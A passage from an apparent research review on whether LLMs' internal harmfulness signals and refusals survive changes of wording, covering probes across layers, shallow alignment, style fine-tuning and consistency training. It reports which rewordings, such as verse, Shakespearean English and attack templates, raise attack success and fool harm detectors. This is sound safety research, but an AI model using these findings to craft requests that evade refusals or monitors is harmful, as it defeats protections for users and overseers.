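In three of these models, the harmfulness component accounts for a good part of the effect. In MPT 7B it contributes very little, which is consistent with the small reduction there. Even without that component, the vectors stopped more attacks than a random vector did, so they must contain something else that contributes to refusal.

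Ball and colleagues also built a vector from Italian translations, which rarely got past the models' refusals. This vector was much less similar to the attack vectors than the attack vectors were to one another. The component the attack vectors share is therefore not simply a response to any change in the text.

The study did not apply the same attacks to harmless requests. If an attack lowered the scores of harmful and harmless requests equally, it would look like suppression in these data, although the ranking would be unchanged. The results are therefore evidence against threshold invariance but don't show whether the ranking survives. The harmfulness direction may also partly represent refusal, since the researchers validated it by showing that adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

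### Which grade of invariance holds for each change

The evidence supports different conclusions for different changes of wording:

| Change | Ranking invariance | Threshold invariance | Causal invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang, dialect, misspelling | Mostly holds against plain harmless requests | Not established | Not tested |
| Grammatical form | Weak support, from a detector with about 70% accuracy | Weak support, from the same detector | Refusal depends on form; the harmfulness direction is untested |
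| Persuasive framing | Fails for Latent Guard; a well-trained probe does better, but selectivity is untested | Not established; most requests missed at a low false-alarm rate | Not tested |
| Disguises typical of attacks | Weak for Latent Guard and varies by model | Fails | Partial support in some models |
| Verse | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence that harmful requests still rank above harmless ones when the style changes is strongest where the wording changes least. Even there, the slang and dialect test rewords only the harmful requests and compares them with plain harmless ones. Harmless requests in slang might score higher or lower than plain ones, which would affect both how well the scores rank harmful requests above harmless ones within that style and the choice of threshold.

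The attack vectors give partial support for causal invariance. Restoring part of the harmfulness signal appears to help bring back refusals in several kinds of attack, so later layers still respond to the signal when the wording is unusual. But this test is indirect, because it removes the harmfulness component from a larger vector. A direct test would add the harmfulness direction alone, at the same strength, to plain and reworded versions of a request.

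The large increase in unsafe replies to requests written in verse could occur because models fail to recognise harm or because they recognise it but fail to act on it. The attack type involving poems lowered the harmfulness signal in older models, which favours the first explanation, but there were no harmless poems for comparison.

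## At which layers the harmfulness signal appears, changes and fades

In a common account of language models, early layers represent the form of the words, middle layers their meaning, and late layers the upcoming output. If this is right, harmfulness scores should vary least with style in the middle layers, much as the analogy with translation predicts. A probe should also be able to separate harmful requests from plainly different harmless ones in early layers, since word form is enough to tell them apart. Separating harmful requests from harmless requests that resemble them should require deeper layers.

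### Where the measurements peak

Three studies each report the layer where a different measurement was highest. Balani and Panda trained probes at every layer and kept the one with the best English AUROC. Aziz and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction at each layer in turn and looked for the largest fall in refusals. Chua and colleagues measured how similar the harmfulness and refusal directions are at each layer.

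| Measurement | Model | Highest at layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, easy negatives (Balani and Panda) | Qwen2.5 7B | 13 of 28 | 0.46 |
| | Aya-Expanse 8B | 3 of 32 | 0.09 |
| Probe, hard negatives (Balani and Panda) | Qwen2.5 7B | 23 of 28 | 0.82 |
| | Aya-Expanse 8B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 |
| Fall in refusals after removal (Aziz and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 15 of 28 | 0.54 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 0.48 |
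| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 32 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of harmfulness and refusal directions (Chua and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |

In both models, the probes peak at a later layer for the look-alikes, as predicted. But these peaks come later than the depth of about 0.5 at which translation experiments find shared content, and Qwen's peak is well inside the range that the three-stage account assigns to the output.

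These peaks also deserve less weight than the table suggests. At the chosen layers, the English AUROC was 1.000 for easy negatives in both models, and 0.997 and 0.998 for hard negatives. In that range, AUROC barely rises as harmful and harmless scores move further apart. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 4 between the means gives an AUROC of 0.998, and doubling the gap adds only 0.002. With 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, an AUROC of 0.997 has a standard error of about 0.003, so chance can easily determine which of several good layers scores highest. When several layers tie at 1.000, software usually returns the earliest, which may be the only reason the easy contrast peaks at layer 3 in Aya.

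AdvBench and Alpaca were already perfectly separable at layer 3, which suggests that the separation relies on shallow cues such as topic words and length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 for the easy contrast, compared with 0.534 for the hard one.

The later peak for look-alikes is some evidence that the representation becomes more abstract with depth, because telling XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts apart often requires working out which sense of a word the user intends. But the probes may have detected the model's decision whether to refuse instead of harmfulness. Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness as opposed to refusal, and cite Zhao and colleagues for the distinction. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. Balani and Panda, however, apply the chat template and read the last token of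 the prompt, which appears to be the last template token. If a model refuses most of XSTest's harmful prompts and answers most of its harmless ones, a probe in a late layer can get the labels right by detecting the model's decision.

A peak also doesn't show invariance, which has to be tested by rewording the requests. The Aya results contain one small hint that the later layer transfers better across languages. The probe from layer 3 had a perfect AUROC in English but reached only 0.989 in French, while the probe from layer 20 reached 0.995 in French on a harder task. In the other eight languages, any advantage of the later layer was too small to make up for the harder task. Applying the probe from every layer to the same translated prompts would be a fair test, and Balani and Panda already have the activations for it.

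Removing a direction shows where later layers depend on it. When Aziz and colleagues removed the direction in the middle layers, refusals of harmful requests fell to almost nothing in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama. Refusals stayed much higher when they removed it in earlier or later layers. Early removal probably has less effect because later layers can add the signal back, and late removal because the model has already used it. If so, removal has the most effect in the layers where the signal can no longer be restored but has not yet been used.

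The direction they removed may partly be a refusal direction, since they took it from the final token and chose the layer by its effect on refusals. In Llama they chose layer 10, which is close to the layer where the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar, so removing one there would also remove much of the other.

### Harmfulness trajectories

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, followed the score through all the layers instead of looking for the best one. They used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each layer l they fitted a harmfulness direction v from labelled prompts, corrected for how activations vary within each class, and scored the last token's activation h by its cosine with that direction:

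p(l) = (h(l) · v(l)) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖v(l)‖)

They call the resulting sequence of scores a harm trajectory. In Llama 3.1 8B, the trajectories of harmful prompts stayed near zero up to about layer 8 of 32, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at 0.4 or more. A cosine of 0.4 means the direction accounts for 16% of the activation's squared length. Harmless prompts averaged near zero at every layer. In a sample of 500 prompts, the mean score for harmful prompts rose from layer 8 to layer 32 in all four models.

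The formula divides by the length of the activation, so the rise is not a side effect of activations growing larger with depth. This correction also raised the performance of a classifier based on the trajectories by 1.3 to 1.8 points compared with leaving both vectors unscaled.

Mohammad and Bayazıt fit a new direction in every layer, so the curve joins up 32 different scores. A rising curve means that harmful prompts line up increasingly well with whatever direction separates the classes at each depth, not necessarily that one signal grows from layer to layer. The paper also offers a proposition that trajectories must rise, but one of its assumptions is that the score increases with depth.

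Their classifier, HERALD, reduces each trajectory to seven numbers, such as its final value, its smoothness and the layer where it first crosses a threshold. They measure it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Variants of the classifier show where in Llama the information comes from:

| Input to the classifier | F1 |
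|---|---|
| All layers, random directions | 77.2 |
| All layers, first token of the prompt | 80.6 |
| Layers 1–10, last token | 80.4 |
| Layers 11–21, last token | 84.2 |
| Layers 22–32, last token | 84.9 |
| Best single layer, last token | 85.5 |
| All layers, last token | 86.3 |

The first token can't contain information about the words after it, so an F1 of about 80 evidently requires almost no information about the request. The first ten layers add almost nothing to that baseline, and the middle and late layers are about equally useful. The middle layers did slightly better than the late ones in Mistral 7B and slightly worse in OLMo2 7B. The signal therefore seems to become readable after roughly the first third of the network and to improve little in the last third. In Llama, using the shape of the trajectory improves on the best single layer by less than a point.

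The depth at which the signal appears depends on the kind of prompt. In Llama, attack prompts crossed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, direct harmful requests at 14.2 and social stereotypes at 19.4 (relative depths of 0.23, 0.44 and 0.61). Attacks may cross first because they often have a recognisable form, which early layers can represent. If so, the score between layers 7 and 14 depends heavily on framing and is far from invariant to style. This explanation is simpler than Mohammad and Bayazıt's, which attributes their method's success on attacks to such prompts revealing their intent gradually and fits badly with the early onset. The groups also differ in content, so confirming that form is responsible would require comparing the same requests with and without the attack.

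On rewording itself, they state that the trajectories are stable under paraphrase but give no figures.

One experiment tested whether the direction affects behaviour by removing it at three depths. In Llama, removing it where the trajectory rises most steeply, typically around layers 14 to 18, lowered refusals of attack prompts from 94.5% to 61.0%. Removing it at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered them only to 89.0% and 88.0%, respectively. This agrees with the finding that the middle layers matter most for refusal. Three depths are too few to show whether layer 10 or layer 16 matters more, and the experiment didn't test the effect of removing a random direction.

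A student's experiment with a larger model includes the control for wording that these trajectories lack. Hoffend (2025), in the forum post *Jailbreaks Peak Early, Then Drop*, compared three prompts at a time in Llama 3.1 70B: a harmless request, a paraphrase of it, and a harmful request on a related subject. At each of the 80 layers, the measure was

net distance = d(harmless, harmful) − d(harmless, paraphrase)

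where d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two activations. In the four categories of ordinary harmful requests, it rose from about 0.002 in the first layer to about 0.35 in the last, with only a small decline after a peak around layer 75. For attack prompts it peaked at layer 66 and then lost 51% of its value.

Part of this rise comes from the method, though growing invariance would also produce a rise. Hoffend added the same token, a space, after every prompt and read the activation there. All the activations therefore start out identical and can differ only as attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Subtracting the distance to the paraphrase from the distance to the harmful request is also misleading. If the distance to the harmful request grows from 0.01 to 0.4 and the distance to the paraphrase from 0.005 to 0.2, the net distance rises fortyfold, yet rewording the request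 still moves the activation half as far as making it harmful.

The late decline for attacks is equally hard to interpret. Hoffend points out that none of the harmless prompts were formatted like attacks, so the format may have caused the decline.

### The direction changes from layer to layer

Trajectories do not show whether the harmfulness direction in an early layer resembles the one in a late layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, measured this for self-harm content. They compared social media posts about self-harm with control posts in four chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Because the study used posts, it is less direct evidence about requests. In every layer, they computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token.

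Directions in neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the average between the first third of a network and the last third was 0.14 to 0.38, an angle of 68 to 82 degrees. The researchers conclude that a direction from an early layer doesn't transfer to late ones.

The angles don't quite establish that. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the early difference can persist while later layers add a larger one beside it. Suppose the early difference has length 1 and later layers add a difference of length n at right angles to it. The cosine between the early and the late direction is then

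1 / √(1 + n²)

and n = 3.6 gives 0.27, the value for Llama 3.2 3B on one of their two datasets. In that case the early direction would still separate the groups in the late layers by as much as before, though it would miss most of the new difference, and added noise could drown it. To find out, one would have to score late activations with the early direction, which they don't report doing.

Because the harmfulness direction rotates with depth, a test of style invariance at one layer is weak evidence about invariance at another. The early direction may depend more on words typical of harmful requests and the late one more on meaning, or the late one may partly represent the upcoming reply.

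In all four models, the best probes in this study came from the last or next-to-last layer, much later than the peaks for requests. Their AUROC was 0.703 to 0.817 on one dataset and 0.923 to 0.972 on the other, so scores near 1.0 don't obscure where these peaks are. However, the peaks may be late because of how Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained the probes. They used unscaled activations and the same penalty on large weights in every layer. Probes need larger weights when activations are small, so if activations grow with depth, the penalty restricts probes on early layers more.

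In at least one model, the separation between the two groups peaks earlier when the measure corrects for scale. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap between the groups' mean scores, divided by the spread within the groups, reached a maximum of 2.20 at layer 14 of 28, compared with 2.08 at layer 27. The mean-difference direction separated the groups at least as well halfway through the network as at the end.

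Even the best layer was sensitive to style. On the dataset with the lower scores, most of the self-harm posts that the probes missed were figurative or referred to news, law or popular culture. The probes also flagged harmless posts, including mental health advocacy and accounts of other people's crises, which share vocabulary with the real cases.

### Where the decision enters

Late layers also have to produce a reply, and the harmfulness score at the last template token gradually comes to reflect whether the model will refuse. Mishra and colleagues applied Latent Guard's score to reworded requests one layer at a time and used Π to measure how closely it follows each model's own refusals. Below a relative depth of 0.4, the score at the template token was as independent of the model's decision as the score at the instruction token. Π began to rise at a depth of 0.4 to 0.5 and in the last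 layers approached 0.49, the value of Π for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. On a separate set of prompts, Π rose from at most 0.01 below a depth of 0.3 to between 0.23 and 0.26 above a depth of 0.7.

The score began to follow the model's refusals at the same depth where it began to catch more harmful requests than the model refused. No layer at either token gave a score that was both independent of the refusal decision and better than it at identifying harmful requests, so these results give no sign of a middle layer that represents harmfulness accurately before the decision affects it. Latent Guard ranks reworded requests poorly, however, so a stronger probe might still find such a layer.

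In Llama, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaks at a depth of 0.38 and then drops. This suggests a possible explanation for the change, in which the template tokens first receive the harm signal from the request and later layers use it to form a decision that also depends on other factors, such as framing.

*SafeDepth* provides interventional evidence that later layers can change the outcome. It studies versions of Llama 3 8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. A probe on the final token reached an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16 of 32. The finding that 62 of 200 harmful prompts were identified as dangerous at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer apparently comes from one of these layer-skipping models, so it may exaggerate the problem in ordinary models. On one set of disguised requests, the layer-skipping model answered harmfully 41.67%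 of the time, compared with 8.33% for the original model.

The researchers then made the model run one normally skipped layer while it processed the prompt. Running layer 18 or layer 20 cut harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%, while layer 23 cut them only to 46.9% and layer 32 made no difference. These percentages are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that the test had only 32 prompts. Still, layers 18 and 20 have relative depths of 0.56 and 0.63, shortly after the depth at which the decision becomes visible in Mishra and colleagues' scores.

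Skipping or restoring a single layer rarely changed whether the model refused. In a stricter comparison that required two automatic judges to agree, skipping one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, running a missing layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one, and 170 refusals did not change. In the examples that *SafeDepth* describes, the probe had already detected harm at layer 16, so the presence of a harm signal was evidently not enough to determine the reply.

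In another example, the researchers copied the final token's activation at layer 16 from a harmful request into a harmless one on the same topic. The model began with something like a refusal, then helped with the harmless task. This is only one example, but it suggests that by the middle of the network the final token already carries a tendency to refuse that can be separated from the request's content.

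Interventions on harmful output point to still later layers. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) replaced each layer's activations from harmful runs with those from harmless runs in six models. The effect on the output was close to zero in the middle layers, large in the late layers and negative in the final layer. This fits the view that late layers prepare the reply, but the study looked at how models write harmful text, and its results may not apply to how they recognise a harmful request.

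### Which token holds the signal

Differences between layers depend partly on which token is measured. The last template token is the same for every request, so any harm signal in it must come from earlier tokens. If the signal at this position starts at zero and rises with depth, the rise may show only when the signal reaches that token.

The signal can also be present earlier in the prompt and gone by the end. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final token of plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models, then tested them on harmful requests with and without a surrounding attack template. The last two rows of the table show results for a second detector, which uses the whole sequence of tokens in the user's message.

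| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token: plain harmful requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Final token: requests inside attacks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Final token: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Sequence: requests inside attacks caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Sequence: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

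The probes missed 696 attack prompts. Doda could locate the original request inside the attack in 279 of these, and in all 279 the probe gave a high score at the request's tokens and a low score at the final token. The harmfulness signal seems to appear while the model processes the request and then fade by the final token.

But the probe behaves the same way on harmless text. When Doda took the highest score over the tokens, the probe flagged every attack and also every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the highest score within an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, while the score at the final token was 0.229. A high score somewhere in a harmful request is weak evidence of recognition if harmless requests score equally high.

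The likely reason is that the probe was trained only on final tokens, so its threshold means little at other tokens. Schwarz's detectors also took maximum values over tokens, but he fitted the direction and the threshold to those values, and the detectors flagged almost none of the harmless XSTest prompts.

Larger probes didn't solve the problem at the final token. Widening the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024 units raised detection of attacks from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. Doda also computed the direction from harmless prompts to the missed attacks. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length fell within the part of the activation space that the original probes could detect. Chance would give about 1.6% for 64 units in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the probes could detect almost none of the difference between the missed attacks and harmless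 prompts.

The second detector compares two statistical models of how activations change from token to token, one fitted to harmful prompts and one to harmless prompts. For a prompt with T tokens and activations z, the score is

s(z) = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

Doda's method caught 652 of the 696 attacks that the probes had missed and raised fewer false alarms on XSTest. But the tests did not include harmless requests inside the same attack templates, so a detector that responded to the template would do just as well. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

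Harmless text after a request can weaken the final token's harmfulness signal. When Mohammad and Bayazıt added unrelated harmless text to attack prompts, HERALD's F1 in Llama fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200, only slightly above the 80.6 it achieved with the first token alone.

In conversations with several turns, harmful content may build up over many messages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), harmfulness directions from the instruction token generally had a higher AUROC than refusal-related directions from after it, and AUROC generally rose as the conversation went on. The harmfulness directions were also more consistently similar to one another, particularly in middle and later layers. This mildly supports a more general harm signal at those depths, at least when researchers read it at the end of the instruction.

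### Does invariance grow with depth?

Few studies measure invariance to style layer by layer, and none of those above scores the same harmful and harmless requests in several styles at every layer. The limited evidence suggests that invariance rises from the early to the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues found that the representations of ordinary paraphrases become more alike across the same layers. When Wang and colleagues applied probes from one harmful dataset to another, the probes also did better at a middle layer than at the first, and about as well at the last layer as at the middle one.

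Dropping the early layers isn't enough to make a score invariant, though. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Latent Guard that ignores the first quarter of the network and standardises the activations. At the instruction token, this version raised AUROC on reworded requests from 0.65 to 0.70, but persuasive framing still lowered its accuracy in all 15 models. Framing evidently affects the middle and late layers too, at least along the directions that Latent Guard uses.

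After the middle layers, the harmfulness score behaves differently at different tokens. At the last instruction token, it most likely plateaus, though researchers have not yet tested this with changes of style. There is no evidence that the score there comes to reflect the model's decision to refuse in the late layers. At the last template token, the score starts to follow the model's refusals about halfway through the layers. Models refuse the same request less often in some styles than in others, so the score there must also vary with style.

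## Whether safety training attaches to meaning or to surface features

If a model refuses a request in prose but answers it in verse, the cause may lie in what safety training taught it. The model can learn to refuse when its internal harm signal is high, or when a request is worded like those in the training data. Both rules give the same refusals on the training prompts and differ only on new wordings. A mixture of the two can be written as

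r = αs + βf − k

where the model refuses if r is above zero. Here s is the harmfulness score, f is how closely the wording resembles the harmful prompts in safety training, and k is the pull towards answering, which may depend on the form of the request. If safety training attaches to meaning, α is large and β is near zero. If it attaches to surface features, it is the other way round.

| Test | Attached to meaning | Attached to surface features |
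|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a new style, same harmfulness score | Refused | Often answered |
| Harmless request worded like a typical harmful one | Answered | Often refused |
| Extra safety examples in one style | More refusals in every style | More refusals mainly in that style |

The first test requires knowing the harmfulness score. If the score also falls when a request is rewritten in the new style, a model that relies on meaning will answer it too, so a failure to refuse doesn't by itself favour either hypothesis.

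### Mismatched generalisation and shallow alignment

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarises two reasons that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 for why safety training fails. One is competing objectives, where an attack strengthens the pull towards being helpful until it outweighs safety. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand requests in forms for which it never learned to refuse, because safety training covers a much smaller range of text than pretraining. This second explanation fits requests written in verse well, but it doesn't settle whether the harmfulness score itself carries over to the new form.

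Qi and colleagues later found that safety-trained models differ from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of the reply, a pattern they called shallow alignment. "Shallow" refers to position in the reply, not to layers or the wording of the request. A model could distinguish requests perfectly by meaning, yet that distinction could affect only the first few words of its reply. Shallow alignment does make refusals fragile, because changing how the reply starts can remove them.

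*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why safety training mostly changes the early tokens of a reply. It assumes, roughly, that a model tends to continue a reply the way it began. The training signal is then weak at later tokens, so each update leaves the model's predictions there close to the base model's, and the signal is weak again at the next update. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the effect to training signals that concentrate on early tokens.

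Shallow alignment is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the log probability of each token in an unsafe reply. At positions 20 to 100, the reduction averaged 3.3 with a baseline method and 9.0 with training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made such tokens about 27 times less likely. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a safety signal can also be read at any point in a reply by inserting the formatting tokens that normally open one. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treated shallow alignment as established, and proposed replacing the fragile refusal opening with an explicit assessment of the request.

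### What exists before safety training

Safety training can attach to a harm signal only if the model has one. Harmfulness can be decoded from base models, but word choice explains much of that. In an exploratory forum post, Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They compared harmful BeaverTails prompts with Alpaca prompts at layer 15 in 39 checkpoints, from the random starting weights to the final chat model. LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, so it has probably had little outside scrutiny.

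AUROC was about 0.9 or higher near the random starting weights. A model that has learned nothing cannot represent harm, so the directions must have picked up differences in the words. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in other vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6–0.8, then rose over training with several sudden jumps. With random labels, the average AUROC across 20 runs was at chance, but single runs at late checkpoints could score very high or very low by accident.

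Applying the direction from each checkpoint to all the others tests when a lasting direction forms. Directions from 1,000 and 10,000 steps worked during pretraining but much less well after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model and includes safety training. Directions from about 80,000 steps onward worked in both stages. The main stage of pretraining ran to at least 900,000 steps, so a lasting direction would have formed in the first tenth of it. This timing is uncertain because the test used the original prompts with their word cues. Even the direction from the random weights reached a high AUROC on later checkpoints.

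Steering is less prone to this problem. Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the final model, which normally refused about 32% of a mixed set of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its replies incoherent or had no consistent effect. Pretraining directions from about 100,000 steps onward changed refusals modestly in the expected way, while post-training directions raised them sharply even at low strength. Subtracting a direction lowered refusals only a little.

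This suggests that pretraining produces a harm-related direction that later affects refusal. It is weaker evidence that safety training strengthened the connection. The post-training directions come from models that refuse, so they may contain part of the refusal direction. They also come from weights closer to those of the final model and might steer it better for that reason alone. Steering with directions for an unrelated concept from the same checkpoints would show how much this closeness matters.

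### Fine-tuning on one style weakens refusal in that style

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) varied style during training and then measured refusals. By style they mostly mean the format the user requests for the answer, such as a list or a poem. That differs from writing the request itself in verse, but neither should matter much to whether the request is harmful.

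They began with 2,134 harmful prompts from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its core phrase. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full prompts than to the core phrases. This comparison does not cleanly isolate style, because a bare phrase is often not a request, and the removed words sometimes included a demand for detailed instructions. In a more controlled test, they added six styles to 50 core phrases. The average attack success rate, or share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose by 1.5 to 28.7 percentage points, with the smallest increase for lists and the largest for Shakespearean English. Asking for a poem raised the rate in only 19 models, and asking for a legal document raised it in only 16.

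Xiao and colleagues suspect that models see so many harmless requests in certain styles that they come to treat those styles as harmless. In the OLMo models, the style phrases that raised attack success shared more word pairs with the instruction-tuning data. But mismatched generalisation better fits the finding that Shakespearean English, which is presumably rare in such data, had by far the largest effect, while lists, which are common, had the smallest.

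To test their explanation directly, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers, in versions that differed only in the requested style, and removed any answers with safety-related content. Attack success rose most when the harmful test requests asked for the same style as the training data. Mixing in instructions that didn't ask for a style largely prevented the rise.

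After training on lists, the model also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. The effect was considerably smaller for requests that shared the training examples' opening words but did not ask for a list. The model had therefore learned a fairly abstract feature, the kind of answer requested, though this feature is still irrelevant to whether a request is harmful.

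They then trained on 10,000 examples per style and tried to repair the damage by adding safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals. The table shows the change in Llama's attack success rate, in percentage points, on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Style of training data | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original wording | 50 safety examples in the matching style |
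|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Fifty matching examples among 10,000 were enough to bring attack success below its starting point in every style. The same was true for the other two models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 12B.

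The middle column partly supports the other hypothesis. Safety examples in their original wording removed the whole increase for lists and code, and 58% of it for poems. In Gemma, they removed only 31% of the increase for poems. Refusals learned in one wording therefore carry over to other styles, but how far depends on the style and the model.

### Why this evidence is direct, and what else could explain it

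Most comparisons of styles use finished models, whose training data contain many styles in unknown amounts. In this experiment, the researchers controlled the style of the training data and kept the underlying requests the same. If refusal depended only on a harmfulness score that stayed constant across styles, training on harmless data in one style should weaken refusal about equally in all of them. The difference between matched and unmatched styles is therefore the most direct evidence that safety training attaches partly to features unrelated to harm.

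The damage sometimes extended to other styles, though. When Xiao and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 legal documents, attack success rose by 52 points on the original prompts and by 56 points on average across six styles, nearly as much as on prompts written as legal documents. Training on news stories raised both figures by only 1 to 2 points. They also report that safety examples in the same style as the fine-tuning data protect against styles absent from that data. But almost every defence in that test kept the average change within about 1 point of zero, so matching the style had little visible advantage.

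A style-specific effect is also possible when the harmfulness score is the same in every style. Suppose that α is 1, β is 0 and a harmful request scores 4 however it is phrased. If the pull towards answering, k, starts at 3, then r is 1 and the model refuses. Harmless training on poems might raise k to 5 for poems only, which makes r equal to −1. The model then answers harmful requests for poems, although they still score 4. This is Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. Matching safety examples would restore refusals by teaching the model that requests for poems can be harmful.

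Shallow alignment may explain how this happens. A model trained on lists learns to open its replies with a list, and so skips the usual refusal. One defence that Xiao and colleagues tested limits how much fine-tuning can change the first tokens of a reply. With this defence, attack success in Llama changed by between −6.5 and +0.6 points across all six styles. The defence failed in Gemma for Shakespearean English, where attack success rose by 26.7 points. Llama also learned some of the styles less well with this defence, which may account for part of the protection.

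Cao and colleagues' results support this explanation, because fine-tuning removed refusals while the harm signal at the end of the request remained. But nobody seems to have measured harmfulness scores in models fine-tuned on a single style.

### Training for the same reply in different wordings

Consistency training is meant to make behaviour invariant to wording. It trains the model to treat a harmful request inside an attack like the same request made directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared two versions. One trains the model to respond to the attack prompt with the reply it gives to the direct prompt. The other trains the model's residual stream on the attack prompt to match its residual stream on the direct prompt, at the tokens the two prompts share at the end. They used 830 to 1,330 pairs of prompts in which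 the model had refused the direct prompt but answered the attack. They tested the model on kinds of attack that were in the training data and kinds that were not.

| | Attack success (ClearHarm) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless prompts styled like attacks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on replies | 2.9% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on activations | 52.2% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
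| Gemma 2 27B, original | 71.3% | 74.4% | 93.3% |
| Trained on replies | 3.5% | 72.1% | 90.5% |
| Trained on activations | 13.5% | 75.6% | 95.2% |

The last column measures selectivity. After training on replies, Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts that looked like attacks, so it had partly learned to refuse prompts because of their form. Gemma became almost as robust with very little over-refusal. The tests with harmless prompts are small, though (86 and 105 prompts). Irpan and colleagues chose settings by a combined score for safety and helpfulness, and report that milder settings reduced over-refusal in Gemini.

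A model's behaviour can become invariant while its internal representations become less so. In a related experiment on sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B, training the model to reply consistently to two prompts increased the distance between their activations.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that training on fixed replies encourages a model to memorise surface forms. In their method the model being trained, called the student, writes its own reply y to the reworded prompt x̃. A frozen copy, the teacher, sees the direct prompt x and scores that reply token by token:

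δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | x̃, y₍<ₜ₎) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Training reduces the average of these differences, so the student learns to write replies to which the teacher assigns high probability given the direct request. The training set had only 100 harmful requests with their reworded versions. On 100 new requests with the same kind of rewording, attack success fell from 32–38% to at most 1% in three models. Training on fixed replies did almost as well, at 0–4%.

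A larger difference appeared when Han and colleagues trained an attacking model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded about 97% of the time on average without a defence, and almost never against the new method. For training on fixed replies, they report an average success rate of 5% in the results section, imply 13% in the abstract, and state in the introduction that the attacker broke 87% of the tested behaviours. These figures conflict, so the size of the new method's advantage over training on fixed replies is unclear. Training on fixed replies also made gpt-oss-20b refuse more harmless requests and reduced its accuracy on three general benchmarks to single digits, while the new method preserved much more of its ability.

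### Tying refusal to the harm signal

HARC, the method from Chua and colleagues, acts on the signals themselves. On a harmful request it penalises the model unless both signals reach a margin m:

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. On harmless requests, the penalty applies if either cosine is above zero, and the same rule applies in the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its replies to harmless requests close to those of the original model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method mainly changed layers 25 to 28 of 32, where the two directions are normally most separate.

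The comparison with ordinary refusal training is informative because both used the same prompts:

| | Attack success, four kinds | Attack success, requests disguised as code | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmless CoCoNot prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
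| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

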